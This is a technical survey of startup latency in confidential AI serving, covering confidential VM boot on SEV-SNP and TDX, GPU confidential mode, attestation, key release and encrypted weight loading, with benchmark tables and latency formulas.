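# Startup latency in confidential AI serving: booting, attestation, key release and encrypted weight loading

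## How a confidential model server starts

Confidential AI serving runs a trained model inside hardware that keeps the machine's operator from reading the model's memory. A bank can use it to send client records to a model on rented equipment, and a developer can use it to place a valuable model in somebody else's data centre. The protection must be in place before the first secret arrives, and setting it up takes time. Startup latency is the time from the decision to start a server until it can answer a request. Any large model takes a while to load because its files run from gigabytes to terabytes. A confidential server has more to do before loading begins, and it handles each byte more often during loading.

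On an ordinary server, the prompts, the generated text, the cache of intermediate results and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) sit unencrypted in host memory and on the links between chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Anyone who controls the host operating system or the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, can read them.

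*Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025), a design paper, describes three parties. The model owner wants to keep the weights hidden from the other two, and the data owner wants to keep prompts and answers hidden from them. The service provider, who runs the machines, wants to assure both owners that it cannot see either. A system may protect the data, the model or both. This choice affects startup because only secret weights need a key before they can load.

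A cold start happens when a request arrives and no server is ready, so the user waits for the whole startup as well as the answer. In a warm start, an instance has already booted and initialised.

### From no machine to the first token

Before the first launch, the model owner encrypts the weight files and builds the guest image, the software the virtual machine boots from. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* limits that image to the inference server, its GPU libraries, startup logic and a few supporting programs, with remote login disabled. The owner also records the image's expected measurement, a cryptographic hash of the software loaded at startup. The hardware computes the same hash at each launch.

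**Allocation.** The provider finds a free host and GPU, as it would for any server, but has fewer to choose from. The processor must support confidential virtual machines, which in practice means Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. The GPU must have a confidential mode, a setting that blocks outside access to GPU memory and encrypts traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a change to this setting takes effect only when the GPU next resets. A GPU that comes from another customer also needs a wipe and a reset, or the next tenant might find leftover data and keys. A provider can do this work before anyone is waiting by keeping idle GPUs wiped and in confidential mode.

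At boot, the hypervisor loads the first pages of the confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts and shields from the host. On AMD chips, a small security processor measures those pages. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe a chain in which each new hash covers the page's contents, its address and the previous hash, so changing one byte or the loading order changes the final value. In a typical launch, the chain covers the firmware, the Linux kernel with its command line and initial file system, and the processor's starting state. The guest must also accept every page of private memory that the hypervisor assigns to it, which lets it detect a later swap. A VM with more memory has more pages to accept. These steps protect the guest's memory and registers from the host, but the host can still refuse to start the VM or stop it at any time.

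**Securing the GPU.** The GPU's internal processors start in sequence, and signature checks keep altered firmware from running. A firewall then blocks the host from most control registers and from a protected region of GPU memory. Finally, the driver inside the VM and the firmware on the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive separate keys from it for commands and for data transfers. Encryption under these keys hides the weights, prompts and answers from anyone eavesdropping on the connection between the CPU and GPU. Gu and colleagues found that message headers and a table of memory addresses remain in plaintext in the shared memory, where the host can see them. The H100, NVIDIA's first GPU with a confidential computing mode, leaves its on-package memory unencrypted and protects it only with access control. Gu and colleagues explain that this is because the threat model treats opening the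 package and probing it as impractical.

Before **attestation**, the model owner has only the provider's word that the earlier steps happened. Attestation provides hardware-signed evidence of what is running, which a service called the verifier checks against expected values. In the sequence that NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes, the verifier issues a fresh random number, and a client program inside the VM gathers evidence from the processor and the GPU bound to that number, so an old response can't be replayed. The verifier rejects unexpected firmware, unexpected measurements and disabled security features. The processor and the GPU have separate roots of trust, so the cloud provider Verda's *confidential compute* documentation treats them as two independent attestations.

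The launch measurement covers the initial state of the VM but, as Asad and colleagues point out, nothing that the guest later loads from disk or network. *EnclaveX* (2026) partly addresses this by adding a second round of attestation. After the VM and its GPUs have passed the first round, a kernel module hashes the running application and sends a signed statement of the result. The application receives its decryption keys only after this step, so both rounds must finish before the server can produce its first token.

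**Key release.** A key service now releases the key that decrypts the weights. In the reference design of Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the protected program opens an encrypted connection to the key service and sends its attestation evidence, which includes a newly generated public key. The key service checks the evidence, encrypts the decryption key with that public key and sends it back. The host relays these messages but cannot decrypt them. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until a server needs it. If a person has to reconnect it, the startup time includes the time that person takes to respond.

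The encrypted weights may come from the guest image, mounted storage or a download after boot. The model owner does not need to trust any of these sources, because the files are useless without the key. For the same reason, the download can begin before the key arrives. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a stricter order, in which the protected environment may pull the encrypted image only after attestation succeeds, so the download cannot overlap with attestation. Once the files and the key have arrived, the loader, the software that reads weight files and places them in GPU memory, decrypts the files inside private memory and confirms that nobody has altered them.

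**Copying to the GPU.** In most confidential systems, the GPU cannot read the VM's private memory. The driver therefore encrypts the weights again, under a key it shares with the GPU, and places them in a bounce buffer, which is memory that both sides can access. The GPU fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it inside its protected region. A secret weight file is thus decrypted, encrypted and decrypted again on its way in, which makes this copy slower than an ordinary one. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) reports that the newer Blackwell generation, with a compatible processor, can use hardware on the link for encryption and no longer needs the bounce buffer. It also states that programs using CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, may run only after GPU attestation succeeds, so in this sequence the copy cannot start before then.

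**Initialising the engine.** As on an ordinary server, the inference engine, the program that runs the model, reserves memory for its cache and prepares its GPU routines, then starts accepting requests. Confidential mode can slow this stage too, because it adds a small delay to each piece of work sent to the GPU. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* attributes this delay to encryption and the launching of GPU routines. The first request then produces the first token, a word or part of a word.

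### How often each cost falls due

Only part of this work recurs with every server. The weights are encrypted once per model release, however many servers later load them. The expected measurement depends on the software image, which can change on a different schedule. NVIDIA warns that a change to the kernel, a driver, the inference server or any relevant configuration alters the measurement, and that somebody must approve the new value before production keys are released again. A driver patch can therefore require a new approval even when the weights stay the same. New weights may need no new image, because the loader Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend is generic and contains none of the model owner's secrets. The expected value is useful only if the build is reproducible to the byte. Asad and colleagues observe that a timestamp left in one program is enough to make a legitimate server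 fail attestation.

Each new instance's startup time includes every step from allocation to engine initialisation. NVIDIA calls attestation "typically a one-time startup event" that adds no delay to individual requests once the workload is running.

Letting users verify the server themselves adds overhead to each client session. In *OpenPcc* (2026), an open design for confidential serving, each server creates a key pair at startup and commits the public key to an attestation token. A gateway caches the signed token, so the server does not have to gather new evidence for each client. The client checks the token's signature, its claims and the server's public key, and then derives a session key. After that, the only overhead per request comes from encrypting the prompt and the answer, and from the encrypted path to the GPU while the model runs.

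### Startup time as a sum

If the steps run strictly one after another, the startup time of one instance is

$$T_{\text{start}} = t_{\text{alloc}} + t_{\text{boot}} + t_{\text{gpu}} + t_{\text{att}} + t_{\text{key}} + t_{\text{fetch}} + t_{\text{dec}} + t_{\text{copy}} + t_{\text{init}}$$

where $T_{\text{start}}$ is the total in seconds and each $t$ is the time for one step:

| Symbol | Step | On an ordinary server | With confidential computing |
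|---|---|---|---|
| $t_{\text{alloc}}$ | Allocate host and GPU | Present | Fewer suitable machines; a GPU reset if the mode must change |
| $t_{\text{boot}}$ | Boot the virtual machine | Present | Adds measurement and acceptance of memory pages |
| $t_{\text{gpu}}$ | Start the GPU and its driver | Present | Adds the firewall and key negotiation |
| $t_{\text{att}}$ | Collect and verify evidence | Absent | New |
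| $t_{\text{key}}$ | Obtain the decryption key | Usually absent | New, for secret weights |
| $t_{\text{fetch}}$ | Fetch the weight files | Present | Much the same; the files are ciphertext if the weights are secret |
| $t_{\text{dec}}$ | Decrypt and check the files | At most a check | Adds decryption, for secret weights |
| $t_{\text{copy}}$ | Copy the weights to the GPU | Present | Adds encryption on the way |
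| $t_{\text{init}}$ | Initialise the engine | Present | Slower submission of GPU work |

The time needed to fetch, decrypt and copy the weights grows with the size of the model, while attestation and key release take about as long for a small model as for a huge one. A percentage overhead for "confidential startup" is therefore hard to interpret without the model's size, because the same few seconds of attestation are a much larger share of a ten-second load than of a ten-minute one.

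A user who triggers a cold start waits somewhat longer than $T_{\text{start}}$. Let $t_{\text{sess}}$ be the time to set up the client's session, including any check of the attestation token, and $t_{\text{first}}$ the time the running model takes to produce a first token. The two waits are then

$$D_{\text{cold}} = T_{\text{start}} + t_{\text{sess}} + t_{\text{first}}, \qquad D_{\text{warm}} = t_{\text{sess}} + t_{\text{first}}$$

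where $D_{\text{cold}}$ is the delay of a cold start and $D_{\text{warm}}$ that of a warm one. Keeping idle instances ready removes $T_{\text{start}}$ from the user's wait, at the price of hardware that earns nothing meanwhile.

The plain sum is pessimistic about loading. A loader can cut the weights into chunks and work on several at once, copying one to the GPU while it decrypts the next and fetches the one after. Let $S$ be the total size of the weights in bytes, divided into $n$ chunks of $c$ bytes each, so that $S = nc$. Let $r_f$, $r_d$ and $r_c$ be the rates of fetching, decrypting (with checking) and copying in bytes per second, and $r_{\min}$ the smallest of the three. With steady rates and enough buffer space between the stages, the loading time $t_{\text{load}}$ is

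$$t_{\text{load}} = \frac{c}{r_f} + \frac{c}{r_d} + \frac{c}{r_c} + (n-1)\,\frac{c}{r_{\min}}$$

The first three terms are the journey of the first chunk. Each later chunk arrives one slowest-stage interval after its predecessor. With many small chunks the whole expression approaches $S/r_{\min}$, and the startup time becomes

$$T_{\text{start}} \approx t_{\text{alloc}} + t_{\text{boot}} + t_{\text{gpu}} + t_{\text{att}} + t_{\text{key}} + \frac{S}{r_{\min}} + t_{\text{init}}$$

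A hypothetical server fetches 100 gigabytes of weights at 5 gigabytes per second, decrypts them at 10 and copies them at 4. In sequence, the three stages take 20, 10 and 25 seconds, or 55 in total. Pipelined in one-gigabyte chunks, they take about 25 seconds. Doubling the decryption speed would save 5 seconds in the sequential loader but almost nothing in the pipelined one, because the copy stage limits its loading time.

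The formula treats the three rates as independent, but they may not be on a confidential server. The VM's processor cores may have to both decrypt the files and encrypt them again for the bounce buffer. If the two stages compete for the same cores, running them together slows both, and using rates measured separately will underestimate the startup time. The formula can also overestimate startup time if the loader starts downloading ciphertext during attestation, because it counts the download and attestation separately even though they partly overlap.

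### Secret and public weights

Much of the sequence exists to keep the weights secret, but anyone may download the weights of many models. A hospital that runs such a model on a rented machine must still protect its patient data, but its server needs no encrypted weight files or decryption key. $t_{\text{key}}$ therefore drops out of the sum, and $t_{\text{dec}}$ shrinks to the time an integrity check takes.

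That check still matters, because a dishonest provider could substitute a model altered to give different answers. A publisher's digital signature lets a customer confirm who published a model and that nobody has changed it since, as NVIDIA explains of its own model catalogue. A remote user must also know that the server checked the weights it loaded. The launch measurement leaves out files loaded after boot, so the builder can put the expected hash of the weights, or the publisher's public key, inside the measured image. The attested software then refuses any file that fails the check.

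If the weights are public, the server can also load them first and leave remote attestation until the first client connects. Secret weights can't be decrypted until the remote verifier and the key service have both responded. In either case, the GPU must pass its own attestation before CUDA programs can run. Copying public weights to the GPU is no faster than copying secret ones, because in confidential mode the GPU accepts data from the VM only over the encrypted path.

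## Bench measurements of booting a confidential VM with a GPU

Several research groups have timed the boot stage, $t_{\text{boot}}$, but on guests without a GPU. They found that a confidential VM boots more slowly than an ordinary one, though they disagree about how much of the delay is unavoidable.

Part of the delay comes from hashing and encrypting the initial memory pages and from accepting the rest. The guest's firmware also has to check the kernel and set up encrypted page tables. Handing control to the host takes longer because the processor must protect the guest's state each time. On AMD machines, one security processor handles the launch commands for every new guest, so guests that start together have to queue.

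### Boot time grows with memory

Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential VMs Explained*, timed SEV-SNP and TDX guests against ordinary VMs on the same machines. The AMD server had a 96-core EPYC 9654P and 768 GB of memory, and the Intel server had two 56-core Xeon Platinum 8570 processors and 1 TB. Each guest had 8 virtual processors and between 8 and 256 GB of memory, and booted a general-purpose Linux kernel with an unencrypted disk. They measured from the start of QEMU, the host program that sets up the virtual machine, until the guest had dispatched all its system services. The table gives the median of ten boots in seconds, and breaks down the time by stage for a 64 GB guest.

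| Guest | QEMU | Firmware | Linux kernel | User space | Total, 64 GB | Total, 256 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VM, AMD | 0.07 | 0.91 | 1.25 | 2.30 | 4.53 | 5.17 |
| SEV-SNP, host kernel 6.8 | 1.28 | 3.80 | 1.72 | 2.39 | 9.19 | 10.01 |
| SEV-SNP, host kernel 6.9 | 6.19 | 1.13 | 1.60 | 6.06 | 14.98 | 30.75 |
| Ordinary VM, Intel | 0.06 | 0.75 | 1.26 | 1.13 | 3.21 | 4.32 |
| TDX | 1.86 | 1.05 | 7.59 | 5.35 | 15.86 | 24.04 |

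SEV-SNP appears twice because Misono and colleagues repeated the test with Linux 6.9, which sets up guest memory differently, and with newer builds of QEMU and the firmware.

*Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) cites earlier work for boot times up to 231% longer on SEV-SNP and up to 394% longer on TDX. Both percentages match the original results for a 64 GB guest, where booting took 14.98 seconds against 4.53 on SEV-SNP and 15.86 against 3.21 on TDX. Both papers say "up to", but the same experiment found larger increases with a 256 GB guest, about 495% on SEV-SNP and 456% on TDX. The SEV-SNP figure also depends heavily on the software, since the increase at 64 GB was only 102% with the older kernel.

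On SEV-SNP, most of the increase in boot time with guest memory comes from the host. With the newer kernel, the QEMU stage took 1.86 seconds for an 8 GB guest and 21.42 seconds for a 256 GB guest. Misono and colleagues attribute this to KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, which separates the guest's entire memory from the host's normal memory before launch. The hardware hashes only the initial pages, however much memory the guest has, so hashing does not explain the increase. On TDX, the guest kernel stage also lengthened, from 4.14 seconds at 8 GB to 10.07 seconds at 256 GB.

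The user-space stage took about 6 seconds on the newer SEV-SNP setup and 5 on TDX, compared with 1 to 2 seconds on ordinary VMs, and barely changed with memory size. This slowdown is harder to explain, but slower switches to the host may contribute. In a separate test, instructions that normally trigger such a switch took 240% longer on average in a SEV-SNP guest and 472% longer in a TDX guest.

*Wallet* (Sabanic, Misono and colleagues, 2026) later measured boot times of 8.3 seconds for a SEV-SNP guest and 3.7 seconds for an ordinary VM. These times are close to the older-kernel result, but the two teams overlap, so they are not a fully independent check.

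### Accepting memory at boot or later

A guest can accept all its memory during boot or wait until a program first needs it. According to *x86: Implement support for unaccepted memory*, a set of Linux patches, acceptance is slow and also forces the host to allocate the physical memory behind each accepted range. A speaker at the Linux Plumbers Conference called accepting all memory in a TDX guest's firmware "a serious boot time performance problem". Linux developers therefore added lazy acceptance, in which the kernel tracks unaccepted memory and accepts it in 2 MB chunks on first use. Phoronix's *UEFI Unaccepted Memory Support Appears Ready For Linux 6.5* reports that this makes a 4 GB guest boot around 2.5 times faster and a 64 GB guest around 4 times faster.

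The time saved matters more for guests with more memory. Gao (2025), in *Accept unaccepted kexec segments' destination addresses*, quotes another Linux developer who needed about a minute to accept 90 GiB with one virtual processor. Four processors cut this to 40 seconds, and adding more did not help. At the faster rate, a guest with 1 TiB of memory would take more than seven minutes to accept it all before the boot could finish.

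However, lazy acceptance only postpones the work. Misono and colleagues ran a program that allocated 32 GB of memory inside a freshly booted guest and touched every page. The program took 28.1 seconds on SEV-SNP, compared with 17.6 on an ordinary VM, and 29.1 seconds on TDX, compared with 15.2. On a second run, with the memory already accepted, the confidential guests' times were within 5% of those of the ordinary VMs.

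Memory acceptance is likely to slow a model server while it loads weights. If the loader reads a large model into fresh memory and decrypts it there, the guest must accept every page the loader fills. The guest then appears to boot quickly, but $t_{\text{fetch}}$ or $t_{\text{dec}}$ includes part of the boot work. A loader that passes all the weights through a small set of reused buffers would avoid most of this work. Comparing two servers by boot time alone could therefore favour the one that postpones more of its boot work.

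### How much of the delay is the firmware's fault?

In *SEVeriFast*, Holmes, Waterman and Williams (2024) tried to boot microVMs as quickly as possible on AMD hardware. MicroVMs are stripped-down virtual machines that serverless platforms start to run a single short function. An ordinary microVM booted in about 40 milliseconds on their machine, but a SEV-SNP guest with OVMF, the standard open-source firmware for virtual machines, spent more than 3 seconds in the firmware alone.

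MicroVMs normally save time by skipping the firmware and loading an uncompressed kernel directly. On a SEV guest, this slows the boot instead, because the security processor must hash and encrypt the first code to run, which takes roughly a quarter of a second per megabyte. A small 23 MB kernel took 5.65 seconds. Compressing it reduced that to 0.84 seconds, and the initial file system took another 2.85 seconds.

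SEVeriFast keeps nearly all of this data away from the security processor:

1. The provider hashes the kernel and the initial file system before anyone asks for a server.
2. At launch, the security processor hashes and encrypts only those two hashes, some small data structures and a 13 KB program called the boot verifier. This takes about 8 milliseconds.
3. The boot verifier accepts the guest's memory, copies the kernel and file system from shared memory into encrypted memory, and hashes them again on the main processor.
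4. If the new hashes match the stored ones, the verifier starts the kernel.

The security processor has measured the verifier and the expected hashes, so a remote party can still detect a substituted kernel. The verifier adds a boot stage to a microVM, but it is so small that this takes far less time than sending the kernel through the security processor.

Compressing the kernel also helps, because the main processor still has to copy and hash every byte of it, even though it hashes much faster than the security processor. Compression shrinks the standard kernel for Firecracker, Amazon's program for running microVMs, from 43 MB to 7.1 MB. This saves more time in copying and hashing than decompression adds, provided the compression format is fast, as LZ4 is here.

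Holmes and colleagues report that SEVeriFast cut the time from launch to completed attestation by 86% with an Ubuntu kernel and by 88% with the Firecracker kernel. The reduction was 93% with the smallest kernel, which had no networking and so skipped attestation. Booting with SEVeriFast still took about four times as long as booting an unprotected microVM. With the Firecracker kernel, the firmware stage fell from 3,181 ms to 25 ms, and the security processor's hashing and encryption fell from 288 ms to 8 ms. More than 90% of the saving in these two stages came from replacing the OVMF firmware.

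The headline reduction therefore depends on whether OVMF has to be that slow. *Is OVMF too slow for Serverless Confidential Computing?*, a 2024 KVM Forum talk by Feldman-Fitzthum of IBM Research, argued that OVMF is not inherently slow with confidential computing. Feldman-Fitzthum removed devices from a test guest one at a time to find the cause of the delay. Boots were slow when the guest had a virtual random-number generator, but the delay came from the setup of a virtual disk controller, during which the firmware saved settings to an emulated flash chip. On a newer host kernel those writes were no longer slow, and accepting memory took less time than Feldman-Fitzthum had expected. The talk did conclude that OVMF is complex and hard to optimise, and that nobody regularly tests many of its configurations.

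The results of Misono and colleagues fit this explanation. Their SEV-SNP guests spent 3.80 seconds in firmware on the older setup and 1.13 seconds on the newer one, close to the 0.91 seconds of an ordinary VM. QEMU and the firmware had changed along with the kernel, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the flash problem, but it shows that OVMF can start a SEV-SNP guest in about a second.

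Holmes and colleagues are still right that a guest should send as little data as possible through the security processor. But much of their 86–93% reduction comes from a slow baseline, so the reduction would probably be smaller against current software. A model server also has less to gain than a function that runs for one second, because two or three seconds of firmware time matter much less when the guest takes half a minute to boot and then has to load a large model.

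Adding checks can also make the firmware stage much longer. *Towards Trust Proof for Secure Confidential Virtual Machines* (2024) reports a firmware stage of 5.3 seconds for a regular guest on AMD's SEV. A modified firmware and kernel raised this to 13.0 seconds, and an encrypted guest image raised it to 26.6. The whole boot went from 21 seconds to 46. Keeping the disk image secret as well as the weights may therefore slow every boot.

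### Why published boot times differ twentyfold

Ramaswamy, Zhang and Ahmad (2026), in *REDUCIO*, list four boot times side by side:

| System | What it is | Boot time |
|---|---|---|
| Kata CVM | Each container runs in its own confidential VM | 6,803 ms |
| Kata microCVM | The same, with a microVM | 334 ms |
| SEVeriFast | A microVM with a small boot verifier | 325 ms |
| Gramine-TDX | A minimal operating-system kernel for TDX guests | 2,977 ms |

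The list gives no sources or test conditions, and its figures come from more than one experiment. *Serverless Functions Made Confidential and Efficient with Split Containers* (Shi, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that matches the 334-millisecond figure, using a SEV microVM on Firecracker with a small kernel verifier. This is essentially the SEVeriFast approach, which explains why the two fastest entries are almost equal.

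The slowest entry, 6,803 milliseconds, is doubtful. Shi and colleagues timed a default Kata guest on SEV at 6,308 milliseconds, so the entry may have two digits swapped. But 6,803 milliseconds is also the boot time of an ordinary TDX guest with 4 GB of memory in published tests of Gramine-TDX. Either way, a full-size guest with standard firmware takes between 6 and 7 seconds to boot under these conditions.

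The Gramine-TDX entry of 2,977 milliseconds is for a guest with 1 GB of memory and 16 virtual processors. Gramine-TDX initialises all its memory at startup, so larger guests take longer to start. With 64 GB it takes 11.8 seconds, while an ordinary Linux guest on TDX takes 8.6. Gramine-TDX starts faster than ordinary Linux only in guests much smaller than a model server.

The tests also use different end points for boot time. Holmes and colleagues define boot as complete when the guest starts its first user program, but include attestation in their comparison with QEMU. Misono and colleagues measure until all system services have started. Differences in firmware, memory size and end point can together account for most of the spread in boot times, from a third of a second to half a minute.

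### Many launches at once

When many guests start together, they queue for AMD's security processor. Holmes and colleagues launched up to 50 SEVeriFast guests at once, and the average boot time rose linearly with the number of guests, to about 1.8 seconds. Without SEV, it stayed almost constant. They suspect the cause is the security processor, whose single core must carry out every guest's launch commands. Shi and colleagues reached the same diagnosis after launching 200 SEV microVMs together, which took 28.5 seconds, or about 143 milliseconds per guest.

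The two results do not fit the same linear trend. Extending Holmes and colleagues' trend to 200 guests gives an average of about 7 seconds. The hardware may differ, and an average is lower than the time until the last guest is ready. Intel's launch software for TDX runs on the main processor cores instead of a separate chip. Shi and colleagues report that TDX has no such queue, although a single launch took 1.8 seconds in their tests.

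This problem is serious for a platform that runs hundreds of small functions per machine, but it should hardly affect GPU serving. A server with eight GPUs can host at most eight guests that each have their own GPU. At 143 milliseconds each, eight simultaneous launches would occupy the security processor for just over a second. Holmes and colleagues measured about 288 milliseconds per guest with standard firmware, at which rate eight launches would occupy the processor for a little over two seconds.

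### What a GPU server adds

A guest that serves a large model often has hundreds of gigabytes of memory. In Misono and colleagues' measurements, boot time between 64 and 256 GB grew by about 0.08 seconds per extra gigabyte on SEV-SNP with the newer kernel, and by about 0.04 seconds on TDX. If the trend continued, a 1 TB guest would take roughly 94 seconds to boot on SEV-SNP and 57 on TDX. These estimates extrapolate to four times the largest guest measured and assume the same software.

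These measurements could easily be too high. Misono and colleagues did not reserve guest memory in advance, which a provider with dedicated GPU servers could do. Memory page size can matter too. Holmes and colleagues found that larger pages cut the time to accept a 256 MB guest's memory from over 60 milliseconds to less than one.

The host must also assign the GPUs to the guest. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system in which a launch script first puts the GPUs into Protected PCIe mode, which assigns a whole group of connected GPUs to one tenant. During boot, an agent in the guest sends attestation evidence to Intel's verification service to unlock the encrypted disk. A measurement of boot time alone would therefore include part of $t_{\text{att}}$ and $t_{\text{key}}$.

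None of the boot tests above includes $t_{\text{gpu}}$, the time the driver takes to start and agree on keys with the GPU through SPDM, a standard protocol.

On NVIDIA's B300 servers, eight GPUs share a switching network, and the provider divides them into partitions of one, two, four or eight. Host software must program the network for a partition before its guest boots. Yin and Wang (2026) found in *The Serialized Bridge* that activating or deactivating a partition takes 10 to 20 seconds per tenant. They give no figure for a tenant without confidential mode, so it is unclear how much of this wait the mode causes.

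The 256 GB TDX guest tested by Misono and colleagues took 24 seconds to boot. If a similar guest booted as quickly on a B300 server, partition activation would bring the wait to between 34 and 44 seconds, before the driver starts or any weights load. A provider could avoid the activation delay by activating partitions in advance, but would have to guess which partition sizes customers will want. If the guess is wrong, the provider must first deactivate the old partition, which also takes time. Yin and Wang also found that outdated partition records on the host can cause errors inside the guest, so they recommend checking the state of the network before each boot.

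We found no published boot time for a large confidential guest with GPUs. The small-VM results cannot be used directly as an estimate because their percentages depend on memory size and kernel version, and their totals leave out GPU assignment, driver startup and partition activation. An operator who needs a figure for capacity planning has to time a guest of the intended size with its GPUs attached, and should separately record how long the first large memory allocation takes.

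## Bench measurements of attestation and key release

After booting, a server cannot read its encrypted weights until it passes attestation, which takes $t_{\text{att}}$, and obtains the decryption key, which takes $t_{\text{key}}$. Published attestation times range from under 4 milliseconds to more than 3 seconds because some teams timed a single step on one processor, while others timed the whole exchange with a GPU and several remote services.

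### The exchange, message by message

An exchange that covers both the processor and the GPU has six steps:

1. The VM generates a temporary key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory. It then asks the verifier for a nonce, a random number that the verifier uses only once.
2. The VM requests a signed report of its measurements from the processor. On Intel TDX, as *EnclaveX* describes, a module in the processor produces the report and a separate protected program on the host signs it. Intel calls the signed version a quote.
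3. The VM sends a nonce to the GPU, which returns its own signed report. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's confidential mode, the GPU derives its signing key from a secret fused into the chip and from its firmware measurements. The report holds 64 records, each with the hash of one component.
4. The verifier follows the certificates behind both signatures back to the chip makers and checks that none has been revoked. It also fetches the reference values, the hashes that genuine firmware and drivers of those versions should produce.
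5. The verifier compares the reports with the reference values and the owner's policy. If everything matches, it issues a signed token.
6. The key service checks this verdict, encrypts the model key with the VM's public key and sends it over.

The evidence must include the VM's public key. Otherwise an attacker could forward a genuine server's evidence, attach a different public key and receive a model key that the attacker can decrypt. In *OpenPcc*, the signed token contains a hash of the nonce and the server's public key. Anyone who receives the token can recompute the hash, and a substituted key would produce a different hash.

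A server may have to check its GPU twice. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes a first check, after which the user can switch the GPU to the READY state. The key service may then require its own evidence about the same GPU. The benchmarks below give no separate time for the first check.

### Milliseconds or seconds?

The shortest times cover only part of the exchange and involve no GPU. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) used CSV, the confidential VM technology of the Chinese chip maker Hygon. Generating a report took 3.369 ms on average and verifying it took 0.243 ms. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) timed only the verification of an attestation document from Nitro, Amazon's technology for isolating cloud workloads. This took 4.849 ms at the 95th percentile. In *CCxTrust* (2024), a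 SEV-SNP guest took 10 ms to produce its evidence, and verification took 7 ms.

The two benchmarks with a GPU measured the time from requesting evidence to receiving the verdict. OpenPcc used a TDX server with one H100. It timed an Intel command-line tool that collects the TDX and GPU reports and sends them to Trust Authority, Intel's cloud verifier. The run also included NVIDIA's remote attestation service. A warm run took 2,032 ms and a cold run took 3,305 ms. The paper does not explain the 1.3-second difference, but the cold figure is probably the better estimate for startup because a new server has never attested before.

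*EnclaveX* timed 100 attestations on a TDX server with an H200, a later GPU of the same generation, and found a mean of 1.16 seconds. Network delay was minimal because the verifier ran on the same host and Intel's certificates were already in a local cache. The test skipped quote verification, because Intel's library could not verify quotes from the team's pre-production processor, and it also skipped any GPU measurements that the verifier did not recognise.

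The GPU may not be the main cause of the delay. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) timed TDX attestation without a GPU, over 500 runs on each of two systems. Attestation took about 0.05 seconds on Google Cloud and about 1.1 seconds on a local server running QEMU. The paper suggests that caching or other differences in host configuration explain the gap. *EnclaveX* also used its own QEMU host, and its attestation time with a GPU was almost the same as the local server's time without one.

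| Source | Hardware | What the time covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* | CSV, no GPU | Generating a report; verifying it | 3.4 ms; 0.24 ms |
| *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* | Nitro, no GPU | Verification only | 4.8 ms (95th percentile) |
| *CCxTrust* | SEV-SNP, no GPU | Producing evidence; verifying it | 10 ms; 7 ms |
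| *Proof of Cloud* | TDX, no GPU | One TDX attestation | 50 ms on Google Cloud; 1,100 ms locally |
| *EnclaveX* | TDX and H200 | Whole exchange, verifier on the same host | 1,161 ms |
| *OpenPcc* | TDX and H100 | Whole exchange, remote verifiers | 2,032 ms warm; 3,305 ms cold |

The millisecond and second figures therefore don't conflict. Signing a report and checking a signature are quick, and the rest of the time is spent collecting evidence through several layers of software and waiting for other services. If OpenPcc's quote took about 1.1 seconds, as on the local server in *Proof of Cloud*, then the GPU evidence and the cloud services took roughly the other 0.9 seconds of a warm run. This estimate is rough because the machines differed and neither GPU benchmark timed the steps separately. Still, it suggests that an operator should time the CPU quote alone before concluding that the network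 or the GPU is causing the delay.

The relevant range for a confidential GPU server is one to three seconds. *EnclaveX* also measured a mean of 15 ms for its second round of attestation, which checks the application itself. The test program did nothing but exit, and the team installed the signing key by hand, so a real inference server could take longer.

### Local and remote verification

NVIDIA offers two ways to verify a GPU. Its *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* describes the remote option, in which software in the VM collects the evidence and a cloud service verifies it. Its *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes the local option, in which the evidence is checked locally but the verifier still contacts NVIDIA for reference values and certificate status. Intel's local GPU verifier for Trust Authority also depends on NVIDIA for this data. Local verification therefore removes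 one request to a remote service, but the server may still have to wait for others.

Caching can further reduce the wait. *EnclaveX* kept Intel certificates on its host, and Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes how the VM caches AMD certificates instead of requesting them from AMD each time. However, an old copy of revocation data can miss a certificate that the manufacturer has since withdrawn.

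A local verdict is also harder for a remote key service to trust, because the service needs evidence that nobody has altered the software in the VM that checks the GPU. The CPU measurement can provide this evidence, but only if it covers that software.

The two GPU benchmarks can't show how much time local verification saves, because they used different GPUs and *EnclaveX* skipped some checks. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) provides a cleaner comparison using Intel SGX, an older technology that protects single programs instead of whole VMs. Attestation took about 15 ms with PALÆMON, a service running on the local cluster. With Intel's remote service, it took 280 ms from the United States, close to Intel's servers, and 295 ms from Europe. The extra distance from Europe added only 15 ms, so most of the delay came from waiting for Intel's service to respond.

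### Separate and combined checks

OpenPcc sends the CPU and GPU evidence to Intel together and receives one token that covers both. A system can also verify the two pieces of evidence separately, but whoever relies on the results must then confirm that both describe the same server. Otherwise an attacker could combine a report from a genuine confidential VM with one from a GPU in another machine.

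No published benchmark appears to compare combined and separate checks of a CPU and a GPU. The closest is *CCxTrust*, which combined the processor's evidence with that of a TPM, a security chip that records hashes of the software a machine runs. Producing one combined report took 19 ms, compared with 25 ms for two separate ones, which the paper describes as a 24% saving. Verification fell only from 18 to 16 ms, so the saving over both stages was 8 ms, or about 19%. Security is a better reason to combine the reports, since 8 ms hardly matters to a model server.

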